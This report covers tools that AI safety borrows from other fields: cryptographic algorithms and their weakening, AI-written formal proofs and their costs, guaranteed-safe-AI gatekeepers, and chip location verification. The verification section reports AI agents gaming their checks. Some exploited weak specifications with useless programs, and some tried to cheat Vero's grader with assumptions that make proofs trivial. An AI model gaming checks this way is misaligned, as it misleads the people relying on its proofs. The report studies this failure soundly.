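Cameras, enclaves, websites and banks all use the same few cryptographic algorithms. Designing a new one is difficult and mistakes are easy to miss, so nearly everyone adopts algorithms that cryptographers have already spent years trying to break. People who use cryptography for AI safety therefore get far better algorithms than they could develop themselves, but a single discovery can weaken many of their tools at once.

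Most signatures today use RSA or elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break both, so NIST has chosen replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on results from an internal version of its Claude model. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) explains that one paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack lattice-based systems, while the other three support the security of these systems.

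The attack is quasi-polynomial, meaning that its running time grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. A simple example of a quasi-polynomial formula is *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. For *n* = 256 this gives 2⁶⁴, while the exponential 2ⁿ gives 2²⁵⁶. For *n* = 65,536 the values are 2²⁵⁶ and 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

The real attack requires an enormous amount of extra computation that this formula leaves out. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and that older attacks need much less computation. One panel member, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, told Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems*,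 that the attack would take "a computer much larger than the observable universe".

CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will make the actual standards easier to break. It still recommends moving to the standards, because a quantum computer could break today's algorithms with far fewer resources. It also recommends combining algorithms based on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remains confident in its post-quantum standards, and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them.

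### A warning about today's algorithms

The more pressing news for attestation is the US National Security Agency's (NSA) December 2 announcement that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes a senior British official who called the discovery new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers, but would not name the algorithms. US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

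*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. These include P-256, one of the most common choices for signatures. The NSA asked operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but it did not put RSA on the same list. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and long RSA keys.

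Google's behaviour supports Valsorda's reading. In March 2027, its Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate issuers' P-256 keys but continue to trust 2,048-bit RSA keys. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) notes that experts had rated P-256 about as secure as 3,072-bit RSA, so one would expect Chrome to drop the shorter RSA keys first. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) adds that Schneier has heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 is broken. This evidence is all indirect, and nobody has published what an attack would cost.

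If Valsorda is right, the consequences for AI safety are serious. Intel's enclave reports carry P-256 signatures, while AMD and Nvidia use P-384. An attacker able to break P-256 could work out the private signing key from the public key in the certificate. They could then forge reports without touching the machine, which would achieve much the same as TEE.fail.

Some zero-knowledge proofs might also be vulnerable. The NSA's list includes pairing-based cryptography, which many blockchain projects use to keep proofs short and which mostly relies on curves of about this size. Breaking those curves could let someone prove false statements. Proof systems that need only hash functions would not be affected, though their proofs are usually larger.

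Old records are at risk too. Someone who recorded the encrypted transfer of a model's weights into an enclave could decrypt it years later if the connection relied on an elliptic curve that had since been broken. A state that later breaks the signing key could also forge attestation reports with old dates, so a treaty body that keeps reports as evidence would need independent proof of when each one arrived.

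### Keys that nobody can update

The software industry can change its cryptography quickly when it is frightened enough. Tsai (2026) reports in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* that eight companies, including Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, jointly urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. On December 4, Garrett calculated that Chrome's deadline effectively gave certificate issuers until the end of the following week to stop using P-256.

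Hardware is much slower to update. Manufacturers build some keys and algorithms into a chip's circuits or permanent memory so that an attacker who takes over the machine can't replace them, but then the manufacturer can't replace them either. Petersson gives the example of the YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely. Its maker can't update the firmware after production, so when researchers found a flaw in 2024, a full fix meant buying a new device.

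Garrett says that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. RSA can replace P-256, but it signs much more slowly. Garrett adds that physically extracting a key from a TPM probably costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, extraction is the cheaper attack, and a P-256 key inside the chip may still be safer than a stronger key on a disk.

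Replacing keys is hard even when the hardware allows it. Microsoft's certificates for checking what a PC loads at startup date from 2011 and began to expire in June 2026. Space Daily's *In 2011, Microsoft signed the Secure Boot certificates* (2026) explains that PCs without the new certificates will keep starting normally but will lack some protection against newly discovered threats. Microsoft had 15 years' notice of the expiry date, but a broken algorithm might have to be replaced with far less notice.

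Chips designed for AI treaties could have the same weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to put thousands of tiny security blocks on each AI chip, which would stop the chip from working without a valid licence. Each block would check licences with an elliptic-curve algorithm and a public key stored in permanent memory. The paper cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. Designers would therefore need an algorithm that stays secure for at least five and a half to eight years, plus the life of the chip.

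Post-quantum signatures may not fit easily into the proposed blocks, each of which would have fewer than 40,000 transistors. An ML-DSA signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. If the algorithm were replaceable, whoever controls the updates could also disable the check. An inspector might prefer a chip that requires two signatures based on different mathematics, so that it stays secure if one fails, but that would make the blocks even larger.

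Commercial demand should bring post-quantum signatures to ordinary enclaves, since banks and cloud companies need them as much as auditors do. Military and intelligence buyers will probably add to the pressure. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a deadline under the NSA's post-quantum rules arrives on January 1, 2027, and Hurst points out that the agency addressed its warning to suppliers as well as operators. Military and intelligence buyers may keep equipment running for decades, so they share a treaty inspector's interest in hardware that remains usable after an algorithm becomes obsolete, and they have much more money to spend on it.

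## Is formal verification still driven from outside AI?

Chip designers started paying for formal verification decades ago, partly because mistakes in a chip's circuits are hard to correct once it is made. Aircraft makers, railways and the US military became buyers too. AI labs had little to do with the method until recently, but in 2025 and 2026 they became some of its heaviest users. Their models now write proofs far faster than people can.

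### How to check every case

Ordinary testing checks a program against its specification only for the inputs someone tries. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to test them all. A proof covers every pair at once, just as algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² for all numbers a and b.

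For systems with a finite number of states, such as circuits, engineers can use model checking. Software follows every possible step from the starting state and reports any route to a forbidden state, so nobody has to write a proof. But a circuit with 300 on/off memory cells has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the software has to treat huge groups of states as one, which isn't always possible.

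A solver instead searches for an input that would make the program break its specification. A tool first combines the program and the specification into a logical formula that only such an input would satisfy. If the solver can show that none exists, the program meets the specification. Dafny is a programming language built around this method. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that programmers often have to add hints when the solver gets stuck, and that most of them have never learned the logic they need to do so.

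Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) can handle almost any mathematics, but a person or an AI has to supply the proof. A small program called the kernel checks each step, so nobody needs to trust the proof's author. But writing the proofs is laborious. The proof for CompCert, a verified compiler that translates C into machine code, is eight times as long as the compiler itself.

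### A counter that must stop at N

Suppose a company wants to limit an AI agent to N requests to an outside service. A small program keeps a counter, *u*, which starts at 0. When a request arrives and *u* < N, the program grants it and adds 1 to *u*. Otherwise it refuses.

Let *g* be the number of requests the program has granted so far. The specification is that *g* ≤ N at all times. Even if *g* ≤ N now, it may not be after the next request. If N = 3, *g* = 3 and *u* = 0, the specification holds, but the program would grant the next request and break it. The proof has to show that the program can never get into such a state. It does this with an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here the invariant is that *u* = *g* and *u* ≤ N.

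- **At the start:** *u* and *g* are both 0, and N is at least 0, so the invariant holds.
- **If a request arrives and *u* < N:** the program grants it, and *u* and *g* both rise by 1, so they are still equal. Since *u* and N are whole numbers and *u* was below N, the new *u* is at most N.
- **If a request arrives and *u* = N:** the program refuses it, and neither number changes.

The invariant therefore holds after any number of requests, and it implies *g* ≤ N. Checking these steps is mechanical, but finding an invariant strong enough for the proof is hard. In a real system, the invariant may be hundreds of lines long.

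The programmer could easily write the specification as "*u* never exceeds N" by mistake. A program that grants every request and never updates its counter would meet this specification, because *u* stays at 0, and a proof assistant would correctly accept a proof of this. Even the correct limit on *g* is incomplete, because a program that refuses every request satisfies it.

| Program | *u* never exceeds N | *g* never exceeds N | Requests within the limit succeed |
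|---|---|---|---|
| Correct counter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grants everything, never counts | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Refuses everything | Yes | Yes | **No** |

The proof also assumes that requests arrive one at a time. If two arrive together when *u* = N − 1, both copies of the program might read the old value and grant their requests, bringing the total to N + 1. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply to the real system.

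### Buyers who could not afford mistakes

In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions because a table built into the chip was missing a few entries. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong, which helps explain why testing had missed the bug. The company set aside $475 million to replace the chips, and chipmakers then invested heavily in proving their arithmetic circuits correct. Intel had to pay for this bug itself, which may explain why chipmakers took it more seriously than physical attacks on enclaves, which mostly harm customers.

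In transport, much of the demand for formal verification came from the need to satisfy safety authorities. Engineers used formal proofs to verify the safety-critical software of line 14 of the Paris Métro, a driverless line that opened in 1998. Since 2011, the main international standard for aircraft software has let manufacturers use proofs in place of some tests.

Amazon's cloud customers write their own rules about who may open which files, and a small mistake can expose a database to the whole internet. Amazon uses solvers to answer questions such as whether any outsider could read a particular file. Neha Rungta of Amazon reported in 2022 that the company was answering about a billion of these questions a day.

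Blockchain projects also pay for proofs, because their smart contracts hold money, can be attacked by anyone, and often can't be changed after release. In 2016 a thief used a bug in one such contract, The DAO, to take cryptocurrency worth tens of millions of dollars.

Mathematicians had less money to offer but contributed a great deal of skilled work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an early landmark, Georges Gonthier's 2005 Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map. The proof took about 60,000 lines. AI researchers later based many of their tests on Mathlib, the shared library built by Lean's users.

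### The cost of seL4

The standard example of how much work a proof used to take is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls everything else on the machine. Researchers in Australia finished its main proof in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or roughly 27 lines of proof for each line of code.

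The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and a lot of new research. About 12 of those went into verifying the kernel itself, and much of the rest went into reusable tools. Trustworthy Systems later put the cost of verified, high-assurance software at $200–400 a line. At that price, a million-line program would cost $200–400 million, which hardly anyone outside defence and transport would consider paying.

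The proof has kept growing as researchers have extended it to cover the compiled program and security properties. *PROMISE* (2026) counted about 66,900 theorems and similar statements in a recent version.

There is good evidence that this work makes software more reliable. seL4's website cites a study that used random programs to test C compilers for cases where they produced wrong code. The researchers found such errors in every compiler except CompCert, despite testing it for about six years of processor time.

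DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether proofs would also stop hackers. Researchers developed their tools on a small open-source quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot (Fisher, *DARPA’s HACMS Program*). At the start of the programme, a team of professional hackers could take over the vehicles remotely, according to DARPA (2025).

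The helicopter was later tested against cyberattacks in flight. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) describes attacks by malicious camera software and by a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attackers compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect the aircraft's safe operation. The engineers had put a small verified kernel underneath the rest of the software, so an attacker who captured the camera couldn't get any further. They hadn't proved the entire helicopter correct, and better attackers might have done more damage, but the test was valuable because it included the real hardware, which a proof has to make assumptions about.

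Military demand for formal verification continues. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its drone mission software on top of seL4 in a simulated flight, without modifying the software. The US Air Force has chosen the MQ-9 Reaper drone as a test platform for DARPA's tools. Speed is part of the appeal, since DARPA says testing a typical software upgrade for an older weapon can take 12–18 months.

### AI labs start writing proofs

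Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would make formal verification mainstream. A proof checker rejects every invalid proof and makes the language model try again, so it hardly matters that models make things up. Kleppmann also expected demand to rise, because people would rather see a proof that AI-written code is correct than read all the code.

Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, released in September 2026, took 11 days and is 13 million lines long, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). In 2024, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had launched a community project with the same aim and planned for it to last several years.

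In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for about 290 of the results, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's Xena blog. Anthropic's lattice papers in November also came with Lean proofs.

The results on ordinary software matter more for security. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the start-up Theorem to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Writing a specification for each library by hand would have been slow, so the team used existing tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs random inputs to make them crash. Each test checks many inputs, and the team turned it into a claim about all inputs up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026)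 reports that the work took a few weeks and that Claude also repaired bugs it found.

In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, with over three million lines of Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives the figure as about 6.5 million, perhaps because it counts different parts of the work.

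| Project | What the proof establishes | Some things it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 7,500 lines of C do what a detailed specification requires | Assembly code, start-up code and faulty hardware |
| Anthropic and Theorem, October 2026 | 239 test programs for 123 libraries never crash on inputs under 64 megabytes | Other ways of using the libraries; most wrong answers that don't cause a crash |
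| Google DeepMind, November 2026 | Selected protections hold for one-to-one sessions and messages in a compiled test program | The rest of Signal's software library |

A proof that software won't crash is much weaker than seL4's proof that it behaves correctly, so comparing a few weeks with 25 person-years overstates the AI's advantage. But both 2026 software projects verified the compiled program that a processor runs, which seL4's original proof did not cover.

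AI labs have their own reasons to fund formal verification. A proof checker can grade an AI's mathematics without human help, which is useful for training. The labs also sell coding tools, and customers can't review all the code those tools write. Anthropic gives defence against cyberattacks as another reason, since AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in ordinary software.

AI labs now drive the most expensive part of formal verification, writing the proofs. They still rely on others for much of the rest, including proof checkers that grew out of academic and corporate research, Mathlib, and Google's collection of tests. Progress would probably continue if aircraft makers lost interest, but a slump in AI could slow it a lot. Users would still have the open-source proof checkers and any models they could run themselves.

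### How often AI succeeds

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI agents can write and verify whole software projects. They adapted 43 real projects, including blockchain software and systems that run across several computers, and wrote 2,705 specifications for them in Lean. An agent had 90 minutes per project to write the program and prove that it met every specification.

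| Model | Projects completed, out of 43 | Specifications proved | Cost per completed project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 | 87% | $106 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 60% | $248 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 65% | $464 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 47% | $317 |

These costs include failed attempts, and the researchers had to estimate the cost of runs that hit the time limit. The best agent's programs had a median length of about 65 lines, so each completed project cost very roughly $1.60 per line, compared with the $200–400 per line that verified software used to cost. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the researchers had already written and checked the specifications, and a kernel is harder than most of these projects. Even after a tenfold correction, the fall in price would be very large.

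The agents usually failed where a proof needed an invariant that many parts of the program shared. They proved 84% of the specifications that needed no intermediate theorems, but only 51% of those that needed a chain of four or more. These rates exclude the run used to measure the chains. The agents also tended to settle on a program early and then struggle with a proof that a small change to the program would have made easy.

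Newer models do better on at least some tasks. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents built on models such as Claude Opus 5 solved 93 to 100 of 100 tasks from another benchmark, VeriSoftBench, without special tools. The agents were given the program and only had to write a proof, and the study did not test them on the full set of 500 tasks. Vero is harder, but the models in its table are now several versions old, so its results probably understate what AI can do today.

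Vero also gives a rare measurement of how often specifications are wrong. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, or that the original program broke it. They confirmed 38 faulty specifications, about 1.4% of the total, across 9 of the 43 projects, and repaired them before scoring the agents. In one case, a specification required a program to accept "=" as padding at the end of encoded text. Another required it to reject all characters between "9" and "A" in the computer's character table, which include "=". Human reviewers had missed the contradiction.

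The true error rate is probably higher, because this method can't detect specifications that are too weak. For example, "*u* never exceeds N" would have passed because the correct program satisfies it.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

When AI agents look for a program they can prove correct, they sometimes choose one that is useless in practice. One of the Vero projects assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, using a fast method that is hard to reason about. Three of the four agents replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment. With 20 workers and 20 jobs there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, so the program would be far too slow to use. But it met the specifications, which didn't include a speed requirement.

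*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The mistake was the same, although this agent passed a set of tests rather than a formal specification.

Some agents also try to cheat the checker. Vero's grader rejected 14% of the best agent's unfinished specifications as attempts to cheat, for example by adding an assumption that makes the proof trivial. A safety team that accepts AI-written proofs therefore needs to check them with software that the AI can't alter.

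Mathematicians have run into similar problems. Buzzard shows how easy it is to misstate Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0. Unless the statement excludes 0, 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This slip is harmless because it makes the theorem impossible to prove, but a different slip can make a theorem too easy to prove. For about 38 of the OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code might assume so.

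Reading the statement can take a lot of work. In one AI-written proof about finite groups, the definitions behind the theorem take up around 5,600 lines, and Xena had found nobody who had checked them all carefully. The checker can also be wrong. In 2026, Lean's developers had to fix a bug in its kernel.

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties have been proved about which part of it. When a proof took years, researchers staked their reputations on proving something worthwhile, and others spent years examining and building on the result. AI can produce proofs much faster than people can examine and build on them. Keles welcomes proofs about compiled programs, which remove the need to trust the compiler, but notes that users still have to trust the mathematical models of the processor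 and Linux.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the difficulty has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. They have a commercial interest in this claim because their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with that decision, but Vero's faulty specifications support it.

AI safety users can borrow a cheaper proof-writer for any purpose, but a bank's specification for its payment software won't help an auditor check whether a log of training runs is complete. Someone who understands the audit will have to write the specification for that check.

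### Security software that AI safety could use

A verified kernel could confine an AI agent the way seL4 confined the helicopter's camera, so that a misbehaving or hacked agent can't reach the rest of the machine. Most other security software that AI safety needs, such as access controls for a model's weights or a small program inside an enclave, is also short enough to verify and has a fairly clear specification. Commercial buyers want much of this software too, because every company that uses AI agents has to control what the agents can open and change.

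Verifying hardware could help catch errors in a chip's design, including flaws in the circuits that isolate one customer from another. It would help less against someone with physical access to the machine. The TEE.fail attackers tapped the connection to the memory chips, and a proof about the software inside the enclave would have stayed valid while they read the enclave's secrets. A proof can cover physical attacks only if the specification and the hardware model describe them, and the chip still has to contain a defence against them.

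### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply proofs to the behaviour of AI systems themselves. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The approach needs a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI's plans against both.

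For example, an AI that runs an electricity grid would propose a schedule for the power stations, along with evidence that the chance of a blackout that day is below one in 100,000. A simple program called the gatekeeper would check the evidence and let the schedule through only if the evidence was sound. Nobody would need to understand how the AI came up with the schedule.

Evidence can be much easier to check than to find, which helps. Suppose a controller halves a power grid's deviation from its proper frequency every second. The square of the deviation then falls by three quarters each second, which shows that the grid settles down. For a real grid, finding a quantity that always falls like this may be extremely hard, but an AI can search for one and a small trusted program can check the result.

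Dalrymple went on to lead the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK government's agency for ambitious research. It runs from 2024 to late 2027. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

In November 2025 ARIA changed the plan substantially, cancelling a competition for a team to train AI models for this kind of work. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that the agency would more likely than not have chosen no winner, because many of the abilities it had meant to fund would probably arrive soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. This was a deliberate bet on spillovers by a safety funder, and the large AI-written proofs of 2026 suggest that it was a good one.

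Ammann, who now directs the programme, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme's applications therefore start with cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware, including systems for containing AI agents, are secure. The programme now looks rather like HACMS, the earlier military programme that ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, ran at DARPA, but with AI writing the proofs.

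The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can write a specification for harm in the open world. For the counter, harm meant granting request number N + 1. For an AI that gives advice on chemistry, harm depends on who is asking and what they do next, and a world model would have to cover human bodies, motives and institutions. Keles makes a related point about ordinary software, comparing a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can specify exactly what an engine should do, but they have no formula for a comfortable seat. A capable AI could make the problem worse because it may find the gap between what people wrote and what they meant, as the agents did with the database and the job assignments.

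Supporters reply that a useful specification doesn't have to describe every harm. Ammann suggests limiting how much an AI's action may raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. The programme also aims to allow for uncertainty about the world model. If three plausible models of the grid gave blackout risks of one in 200,000, one in 150,000 and one in 2,000, a cautious gatekeeper would use the highest risk and reject the schedule. After approval, monitoring software would keep comparing the model's predictions with what happens and warn people when the two diverge.

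This reply is fairly convincing for power grids, where engineers already have good models and agree on what counts as failure, but much less so for a general-purpose assistant. Taking the worst of three models helps only if one of them is roughly right, and nobody has an adequate model of what millions of people will do with an assistant's answers. Someone would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable and to whom, which Ammann treats as a question for the people affected as well as for mathematicians. A company could still use a proof to stop such an assistant from opening files or network connections without permission, but it would need other methods to judge whether the advice is safe.

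## Which industries supply the tools for tracking AI chips?

Enclaves and proofs can't reveal undeclared data centres. Finding those requires tracing AI chips after they leave the factory, and nobody sells a product that does the whole job. Governments and researchers instead combine tools that customs services, freight companies, armed forces, data centre operators and bookmakers paid for. Since May 2025, the US Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a reliable way to detect whether exported AI chips have ended up where they shouldn't.

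### Borrowed tools

| Tool | Original buyers | What it shows about AI chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and trade records | Customs services; firms researching suppliers and rivals | Who shipped what to which country | Smugglers lie on the forms |
| Freight trackers | Shippers of medicines, food and electronics | Where a crate is during its journey | Anyone who finds the tracker can remove it |
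| Checks for counterfeit parts | Armed forces and aircraft makers | Whether a chip is genuine, and sometimes which chip it is | Somebody usually has to handle the chip |
| Satellite images | Military and intelligence agencies | Where large data centres are | The roof hides the chips |
| Fleet management software | Data centre operators | The condition and rough location of connected chips | The operator has to install it |
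| Online location checks | Gambling and financial companies | How people fake their location | They mostly rely on signals that don't reach a data centre's chips |

Customs records are a cheap place to start, because trade-data companies already collect and sell them. But the codes on customs forms group AI servers with many other computers. NVIDIA's *Security and Compliance* lists two cargo-security schemes among the company's credentials, a voluntary American one called CTPAT and an Indian one. US Customs started CTPAT after the September 11 attacks to stop terrorists from hiding weapons in cargo. Schemes like this protect a shipment on its way to the buyer, so they do little to prevent smuggling by the buyer.

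Freight trackers have a similar limit, because they follow the crate and stop being useful when somebody unpacks the server. Drug companies use them to make sure vaccines stay cold, and electronics companies use them against theft. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought might be diverted to China.

Armed forces have spent money on making sure that electronic parts are genuine. In 2012 a US Senate committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in the military supply chain, involving more than a million parts. Smuggled AI chips are usually genuine, so a test for fakes won't catch them. But a chip identity that nobody can copy helps with both counterfeiting and smuggling, because officials can also use it to look up who bought the chip.

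The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of some AI data centres partly from the cooling equipment visible in commercial satellite images. This works best for very large sites. Ten thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, need roughly 14 megawatts, which many existing data centres could supply without a new building. Installing a smuggled shipment of that size might therefore cause no change visible in satellite images.

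Online gambling contributed expertise in catching people who lie about where they are. Each American state decides whether to allow online betting, so a betting company has to check that its customers are inside the right state. GeoComply, a Canadian company, built its business on these checks. In February 2026, it and an advocacy group, the American Security Fund, published *The Chip Security Act*, a paper supporting the bill of that name. According to the paper, GeoComply's technology is on more than 200 million devices. The paper also cites a precedent from finance, where the US Treasury already recommends that companies use location data to avoid serving people in sanctioned countries. The precedent supports the policy better than the technology, because a betting app can use a phone's GPS and nearby Wi-Fi networks, but AI chips need another method.

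### Timing a reply

GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The main alternative is delay-based location verification, in which a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes to arrive.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. It has to travel to the chip and back, so:

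greatest possible distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away.

GeoComply gives the example of a chip in Malaysia and a server in Singapore. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 300 km from Singapore, so a reply could arrive in about 3 milliseconds. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there takes at least 26 milliseconds. Sending traffic through a computer in another country, which people often do to mislead websites about their location, would not disguise a chip in Shenzhen, because a computer in Malaysia would still have to pass the message to Shenzhen and wait for the answer.

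GeoComply calls it physically impossible to make a chip look closer than it is, which is true only if the server calculates distance using the fastest possible signal speed. Radio signals travel through air at about 300,000 km per second, and some financial traders already use microwave links because they are faster than fibre. A cautious calculation would use this higher speed, so a 10-millisecond reply would place the chip within 1,500 km of the server instead of 1,000 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.

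A single server can only show that a chip is somewhere within a circle around that server. Suppose two servers are 1,500 km apart and each gets a reply from the chip within 10 milliseconds. If the signals travel at fibre speed, the chip must be where the two circles overlap, an area 500 km wide and about 1,300 km long. This is a seventh of the area of either circle, and a third server could shrink it further. Using several servers also makes the system harder to corrupt, because they can time messages to one another, and if someone has moved one of them, its times will be wrong.

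Distance from a border matters too. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a server would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to confirm that a chip there hadn't crossed the border, and so would have to be in or near the city. This is why proposals for worldwide checks involve hundreds of servers close to the main data centres.

Congestion and indirect cable routes weaken the result because the test can't distinguish the delays they cause from distance. Messages wait in queues, and cables bend around mountains and coastlines. If a chip 300 km away answers in 8 milliseconds, the reply shows only that the chip is within 800 km. Repeating the test reduces the error from congestion, since only the fastest reply matters, but not the error from indirect cables. If one message in 20 avoids the queues, the chance that all of 100 messages get stuck is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

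The method can rule out that a chip is in China, but it can't confirm that one is there, because a slow reply might come from Shenzhen or from a legitimate data centre in Malaysia with a bad connection. Officials would have to follow up slow replies in some other way, and many false alarms could waste a lot of their time.

The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key that stays inside it. Otherwise, a smuggler could use an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China. The same trick would work if someone extracted the key, as in the TEE.fail attacks. As in other forms of attestation, the server puts a new random number in each message. Signing takes time, and every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius unless the server knows how much signing time to subtract.

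Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A signal covers that distance and back in a third of a millisecond, so small delays greatly affect the result. Twenty miles is accurate enough to tell most countries apart but not neighbouring data centres. The method also can't show who is using a chip, which a Chinese company might be renting over the internet.

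### How much smuggling is there?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. Transformer contrasted this with reports that vendors in Shenzhen were openly selling restricted H100s, and with a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. On December 3, 2026, Huang acknowledged to senators that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The number of smuggled chips is still disputed.

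Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the usual smuggling method to Transformer. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. A shipment may contain anywhere from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. Ten thousand H100s in their servers weigh about 160 tonnes, so the larger shipments must leave some trace at an airport or port, but someone has to look for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export rules, has few people to do this.

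GeoComply describes three of the smuggling cases that US prosecutors brought in the second half of 2025. In one, prosecutors accused four people of conspiring to send thousands of Nvidia GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In another, they accused two businessmen of using straw purchasers, who pose as the real customer while buying for someone else. More recently, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that federal investigators were looking into unlawfully rerouted chips and that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian companies.

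An allegation about the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek illustrates the case for regular location checks. GeoComply cites a report in The Information that people installed thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in data centres outside China, waited until server companies had inspected them, then took the equipment apart and shipped it to DeepSeek. If this is right, inspectors would have found nothing wrong soon after delivery, but weekly location checks would have revealed that the chips were gone.

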